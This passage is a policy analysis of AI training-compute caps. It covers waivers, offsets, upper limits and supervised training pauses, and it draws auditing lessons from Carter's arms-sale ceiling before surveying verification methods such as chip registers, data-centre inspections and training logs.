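| Approval by several governments | A government favouring its own companies | Decisions take longer, and governments may trade favours |

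Waiver fees are hard to set. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about a million dollars, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost around $100 million. A fee that doubled this cost would stop most universities but probably not a company that hoped to earn billions from the model. The regulator could instead auction a fixed number of waivers to find out how much applicants wanted them, but the highest bidder may not be the safest developer. An auction would make sense only among applicants that had already passed a safety review.

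A quota for waivers would have to shrink quickly as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a regulator that allowed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year would have to cut that to 10²⁶ in the second and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the third to keep the resulting capability constant. But applicants would also need less compute for the same work, much as farmers needed less methyl bromide once they had substitutes.

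Outside review seems worthwhile, but the reviewers should assess only whether the project needs the compute and how dangerous the model might be. A minister or a group of governments should decide whether the benefits justify the risk, since that is a political question, and should give reasons. The regulator should also announce each decision to everyone at once. Reports about biofuel exemptions have moved credit prices, and EPA says it intends to coordinate its announcements so that refineries and traders learn of them at the same time. News of a waiver could similarly move an AI company's share price.

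Requiring several governments to approve a waiver would make it harder to get, but only if their interests differ. Under the American and Chinese vetoes that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, each government might accept the other's waiver in return for its own.

### A yearly ceiling with three waivers

Suppose a country caps total compute for large-scale training at 10²⁷ FLOP a year and divides this equally among ten developers, so each may use 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator then grants three of them waivers for another 10²⁶ FLOP each.

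| | Without offsets | With full offsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers with waivers | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Other seven developers | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Total | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Change for each of the seven | None | 43 percent less |

Offsets keep the country within its ceiling, which it would otherwise exceed by 30 percent, but they leave each of the seven other developers with only about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator grants the waivers in September, a developer that has trained at a steady rate will already have used more than that.

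The regulator could postpone the cuts until the following year, as EPA has done. If it offset 70 percent of the waived compute, it would lower the next ceiling by 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Total compute over the two years would then be 2.09 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 4.5 percent above the two original ceilings combined. This is much better than no offset, but it depends on officials carrying out an unpopular cut a year later.

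Setting compute aside before anyone applies would be safer. The regulator could give each developer 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of the year and keep 3 × 10²⁶ in reserve. It could then grant the same three waivers without exceeding the ceiling or taking back anyone's allowance. A fourth applicant would wait until the next year. The main risk is that officials would feel obliged to use the whole reserve, as Graves and his colleagues did with the arms ceiling, so any unused part should expire.

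The regulator could also require the applicant to offset the extra compute. Under GATT, a country that used the escape clause was expected to compensate its trading partners. Similarly, a developer could buy unused allowance from others before training. That would keep the total allowance constant and discourage waiver applications of little value, although rich companies could buy up much of the supply.

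### Why offsets do not repair a per-run cap

Now suppose the limit is a per-run cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator lets one developer use 10²⁶ and cancels ten other runs of 10²⁵ each to offset the waiver. Total compute is unchanged, but the largest model has still used ten times the cap. Cancelling the smaller runs, which the cap allowed, does not reduce the size of the largest one.

A higher limit that no waiver can exceed would work better. If the regulator could grant waivers only up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, no legal run would exceed that size, however many waivers it granted. The drafters should base this upper limit on what they think is too dangerous to allow, and set the ordinary cap some way below it.

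This arrangement gives the regulator discretion where mistakes are more tolerable and applies a simple rule elsewhere. Developers would probably move towards the upper limit and then lobby to raise it. A severe enough crisis could still lead a government to abandon that limit, as Rosendorff and Milner's theory predicts for a rule with no usable escape clause, but the regulator could use its discretion to deal with most ordinary requests.

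Supervision could make the waived runs less risky. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could require pauses at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, test the model at each one, and decide whether training could continue. A developer with 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier would need about 29 days to train the model without pauses. Four pauses of two weeks would add 56 days and nearly triple the project's length. The developer could use its chips for other permitted work during the pauses, but it would still lose time to competitors.

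Inspectors would also need some control over the finished model. They could require the developer to keep the model's parameters on secure machines, forbid it from training other models on the outputs, and make it apply each year for permission to keep using the model. Yearly renewal would give a waiver some of the reversibility of a methyl bromide exemption, as long as nobody had stolen a copy of the model.

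Supervised projects still need the upper limit, because tests can miss a dangerous ability and a model might cause harm between one pause and the next. Inspectors who have watched a project for months may also be reluctant to stop it near the end. The limit at least restricts how large a model they can wrongly approve.

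## Auditing a cap and its exemptions

Even a carefully designed waiver system needs outside checks, because officials can formally comply with a limit that restrains less each year. Carter reported that arms sales in fiscal 1978 had ended just below the ceiling. To find out whether the ceiling had restrained sales, an auditor would have had to check the sales it didn't cover, the sales moved to later years and the accounts used to set the baseline.

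### Seven measures

An auditor could calculate the measures below each year for a compute cap or a similar limit. The warning signs are matters of judgement, and the auditor would need a few years of figures to learn what is normal.

| Measure | Data needed | Cause for concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of activity outside the limit | All activity, including exempt activity | The share keeps rising |
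| Approval rate | Every waiver request, including withdrawn ones, with its size and outcome | The rate climbs, or large requests succeed more often than small ones |
| Carry-over | Amounts moved between periods, with the date of the original commitment | The amount postponed exceeds the year's planned cut |
| Reclassified items | Dated rulings on what counts, with the amounts affected | Nearly all the rulings loosen the limit |
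| Changes to the baseline | Original and corrected figures, with reasons | A correction is as large as the planned cut |
| Time to decision | Dates of first contact, application and decision | Decisions get faster without extra staff |
| Largest exempted run | Compute of every run above the cap | The largest run grows from year to year |

A per-run cap has no baseline, so an auditor would track changes to the cap and to how FLOP are counted. The largest exempted run matters most under a per-run cap because a single waiver can undo the cap.

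The approval rate is the easiest measure to misread. If developers make 100 requests and the regulator approves 40, the approval rate is 40 percent. If the regulator first persuades developers to withdraw 50 of the 60 requests it would have refused, the rate among the remaining requests is 80 percent, although the same 40 runs go ahead.

A cap may also need few waivers because it restricts little. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that President Carter's limits on arms sales had needed relatively few presidential exceptions. Pearson points out that this could mean the limits had not greatly constrained anyone who wanted to sell.

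An auditor should compare decision times with the use of exemptions, because a long wait gives applicants a reason to look for an exempt route. Slow decisions are sometimes useful, however. According to Pearson, American government arms sales took six months to several years to approve, compared with one to three weeks in Britain, and supporters of arms control welcomed the delay.

### The record of refusals

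The executive branch offered its refusals of arms sales as evidence of restraint. Fasick told Congress that this evidence was questionable, because officials kept no systematic record of refusals and had no consistent criteria for counting them. When GAO's auditors examined the claims, they found several problems:

- Officials had turned away a possible $2 billion sale of ships but did not report it, because they feared a controversy at home over the economic effects.
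- They did not refuse one item on the list until nine months after they had given the list to Congress.
- They had refused several other items before Carter's policy began.
- In two cases the United States sold or released items that officials had already reported as refused.

The unreported ship sale made the policy look weaker than it was, while the other errors made it look stronger. The sale was worth $2 billion, twice what the White House claimed for all 614 refusals in Carter's first 15 months, although Fasick did not say whether it fell in that period or name the buyer. The buyer may have been Iran, given its $2 billion order for European warships in 1978.

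According to Pearson, officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said they could not put a dollar value on refused sales or compare them with earlier years. Part of this difficulty is real, because a country that an embassy talks out of buying a weapon may never file a request, while another may ask for the same fighter jet three times.

Fasick thought refusals could become a credible measure if officials set criteria and kept proper records. A compute regulator could number each request when the developer first makes contact, define what counts as a refusal, and update the entry if the developer applies again. Otherwise, it might still count a run as refused after approving nearly the same run the next year.

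Poor records are still a problem in American arms sales. In 2025 GAO examined how the State Department decides whether to tell Congress that a foreign partner may have misused American weapons. The department had written up its decisions on three incidents but could not provide similar documents for more than 150 others. It had no formal procedure for making or recording these decisions.

### Access for auditors

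Because the executive branch withheld documents and interviews, GAO's auditors had trouble determining each agency's role, though Fasick believed they had enough evidence for their conclusions. GAO also reported that when the Defense Department forgave part of a buyer's costs, it did not have to tell Congress the amount or the reason.

The executive branch wanted to keep officials' advice confidential, but an auditor needs only dates, amounts, outcomes and formal rulings to calculate all seven measures. A law creating a compute cap could give auditors automatic access to these facts and still keep the advice confidential. Legislators should settle the auditors' access before the regulator grants its first waiver, because officials who have made questionable decisions will have a reason to resist it later.

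### An audit of fiscal 1978

The table applies the measures to the first year of Carter's ceiling, using sales in place of training runs.

| Measure | Result | Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share outside the ceiling | About 37 percent of government sales, up from about a quarter in 1977 | Usable |
| Approval rate | Unknown | Missing |
| Carry-over | At least $1 billion, or 12 percent of the ceiling | Incomplete |
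| Reclassified items | A few known disputes, but no total | Missing |
| Changes to the baseline | Corrections removed most of the announced cut | Usable, but GAO's two audits differ |
| Time to decision | No figures for the year | Missing |
| Largest exempted sale | No complete list of exceptions | Missing |

Pearson puts government arms sales in 1978 at $13.5 billion. Since $8.54 billion counted under the ceiling, about $5 billion did not. Adding companies' own sales brings the total to $15.2 billion and the uncounted share to 44 percent.

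The Pentagon's revised estimate of government sales for 1977 was $11.3 billion. About $8.7 billion of that was in the categories the ceiling later covered, which leaves 23 percent outside. The errors GAO found could raise that share to 28 percent. Either way, the uncounted share grew considerably in the ceiling's first year. An auditor should have asked which exempt sales had grown and why, although the growth alone doesn't prove evasion.

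The figures are also good enough to test Carter's claim, in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, that sales under the ceiling had fallen by 8 percent. Counting the Saudi F-15 sale in full raises the 1978 total to $9.54 billion, and removing the $594 million error from the $9.3 billion baseline lowers it to about $8.7 billion. With both changes, sales rose by about 10 percent. Using the smaller correction in GAO's second audit, they rose by about 8 percent. Both calculations assume that officials had not split any sales in 1977 and that the 1978 accounts were otherwise correct. Nobody has established either assumption.

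A change in how the budget counted foreign sales made such checks harder. From fiscal 1977, the budget included only the part of foreign sales agreements for which the government expected to place orders that year. According to Pearson, GAO estimated that this reduced reported budget authority for 1977 by $12 billion to $13 billion. The change did not directly affect the ceiling, but anyone who used the budget to check sales under it could easily have compared figures that measured different things.

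The approval rate for 1978 is missing, but the next year's can be estimated. In fiscal 1979, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency advised on 1,360 proposed sales and objected to 199, and most of its objections succeeded. If no other agency had blocked a sale, officials would have approved between 85 and 93 percent of the proposed sales. This is only a rough guide because it leaves out requests that embassies discouraged and does not account for the size of the sales.

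Some of the missing information probably exists. Pearson estimates that 88 of 126 large cases went to the White House, and the national security adviser sent the president files summarising the agencies' views. Those files should contain dates and outcomes, so historians may be able to fill some of the gaps if the government declassifies the files.

An auditor could therefore have accepted that Carter met the ceiling under his administration's own rules, but not that sales fell by 8 percent. The auditor would also not have had enough evidence to say how often the ceiling stopped a sale.

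### What an auditor of compute would need

Current compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check them. The paper rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to practical use. An auditor would mainly rely on four kinds of evidence.

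| Evidence | What it can reveal | Readiness | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from cloud providers | Customers, chips, hours and power use | Providers already collect the data | Privately owned data centres; work spread across providers |
| Chip register | Owners and locations of chips | Near-term | What the chips do; older chips that nobody declares |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Ready to use | Activity between visits; undeclared sites |
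| Logs of training runs | Compute used for each model | Independent verification needs more research | Runs that nobody declares |

Cloud providers could start reporting soon because they need most of this information for billing. Software can also help them recognise training from patterns in power and network use. In one set of tests, the software was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

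Even software that identifies training jobs with 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the software is equally accurate for both kinds. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Only about one in six flagged jobs would be training, so an auditor would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

The reporting threshold also has to be low enough to cover clusters that could quickly exceed the cap. Biden's executive order, since revoked, required owners to report computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster half that size, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster.

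A chip register would be easier to build than most industrial registers because so few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days. Such a cluster would be hard to hide, and nobody has shown that one exists, but a register that began with new chips would not rule it out.

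An auditor may also know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed the chips for only 15 percent of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. Software could check a chip's location by measuring how quickly the chip answers messages from servers in known places, since signals cannot travel faster than light. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

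Inspectors can visit data centres without any new technology, but they can't watch every site continuously. They also need to know where to go. In one test of satellite images, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed every smaller one. The sample included only four smaller sites, so the test doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could find.

Training logs are the most direct evidence of how much compute a run used, which is what a per-run cap limits, but a developer could falsify them. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used. An auditor can then repeat parts of the training and check that the results match. Ansari considers this method to be at the research stage because no efficient protocol yet provides strong security for the largest runs.

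Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. According to estimates in Ansari's paper, secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and installing enough of them would take another four years. If the work began now, they would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

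Until then, an auditor could learn a good deal by comparing imperfect records. Suppose the register lists 20,000 H100s at a site, electricity use suggests that they were heavily used for 60 days, and the developer's logs cover only 30. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the other 30 days, twice a cap of 10²⁵. Power use alone can't show whether they were training a model or answering customers' requests, but the auditor would know which site and which month to ask about.

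None of these methods fully solves the problem of capability gained outside the main training run. Ansari's survey of controls on models in use finds that 15 of 20 methods rely on technology that commercial providers already operate, but none is adequate against a well-equipped state that runs the model itself. Training may also become harder to find, because companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the largest models.

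### Secret runs and three kinds of reporting

Companies have commercial reasons to keep training details private, and governments would guard military projects even more closely. If a cap exempts military runs and the government keeps them secret, an outside auditor cannot calculate what share of compute falls outside the cap or identify the largest exempted run.

An auditor who knows the number of chips at a site can at least set an upper bound on how much computing it can do. With 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a military data centre cannot perform more than about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That bound is too loose to show compliance, since it is more than three times the highest of the proposed caps. But if the number of chips doubled, the auditor would know that the exemption could cover much more computing than before.

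Public reporting would let researchers, rival companies and voters look for mistakes, but the missing ship sale suggests that officials may leave out anything likely to embarrass them. One country's reports also do not show what other countries are doing. Fasick said the United States was the only arms supplier that openly published its transfers, so GAO had no satisfactory way to measure the world arms trade.

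A regulator can protect some secrets by publishing only totals, but this works less well when there are few developers. If two companies receive waivers and the regulator publishes their combined compute, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. The regulator could instead publish a range for each run, such as 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Confidential reporting lets the regulator see complete logs, but the public then has to trust the regulator. Ansari relays warnings that central control over compute could help established companies gain influence over the regulator, or help an authoritarian government suppress research. An auditor who answers to the legislature should therefore have access to the regulator's files and publish the seven measures independently.

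Neither arrangement would do much to reassure a rival country. For an international cap, governments would probably want to inspect one another's data centres or send inspectors from a shared agency. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and countries that import chips may object to controls that chip-producing countries could operate from abroad. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict, and that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed.

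One proposal is for the inspected country and its inspectors to run checks on a neutral group of computers that both trust. Another is to design chips so that tampering leaves evidence, even if a determined state can still tamper with them. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent and looks for signs of tampering.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and political objections may stop inspections before technical problems do. Their study doesn't cover these objections or explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A military exemption would make those checks harder, because foreign inspectors probably couldn't enter the data centres that worried their governments most.
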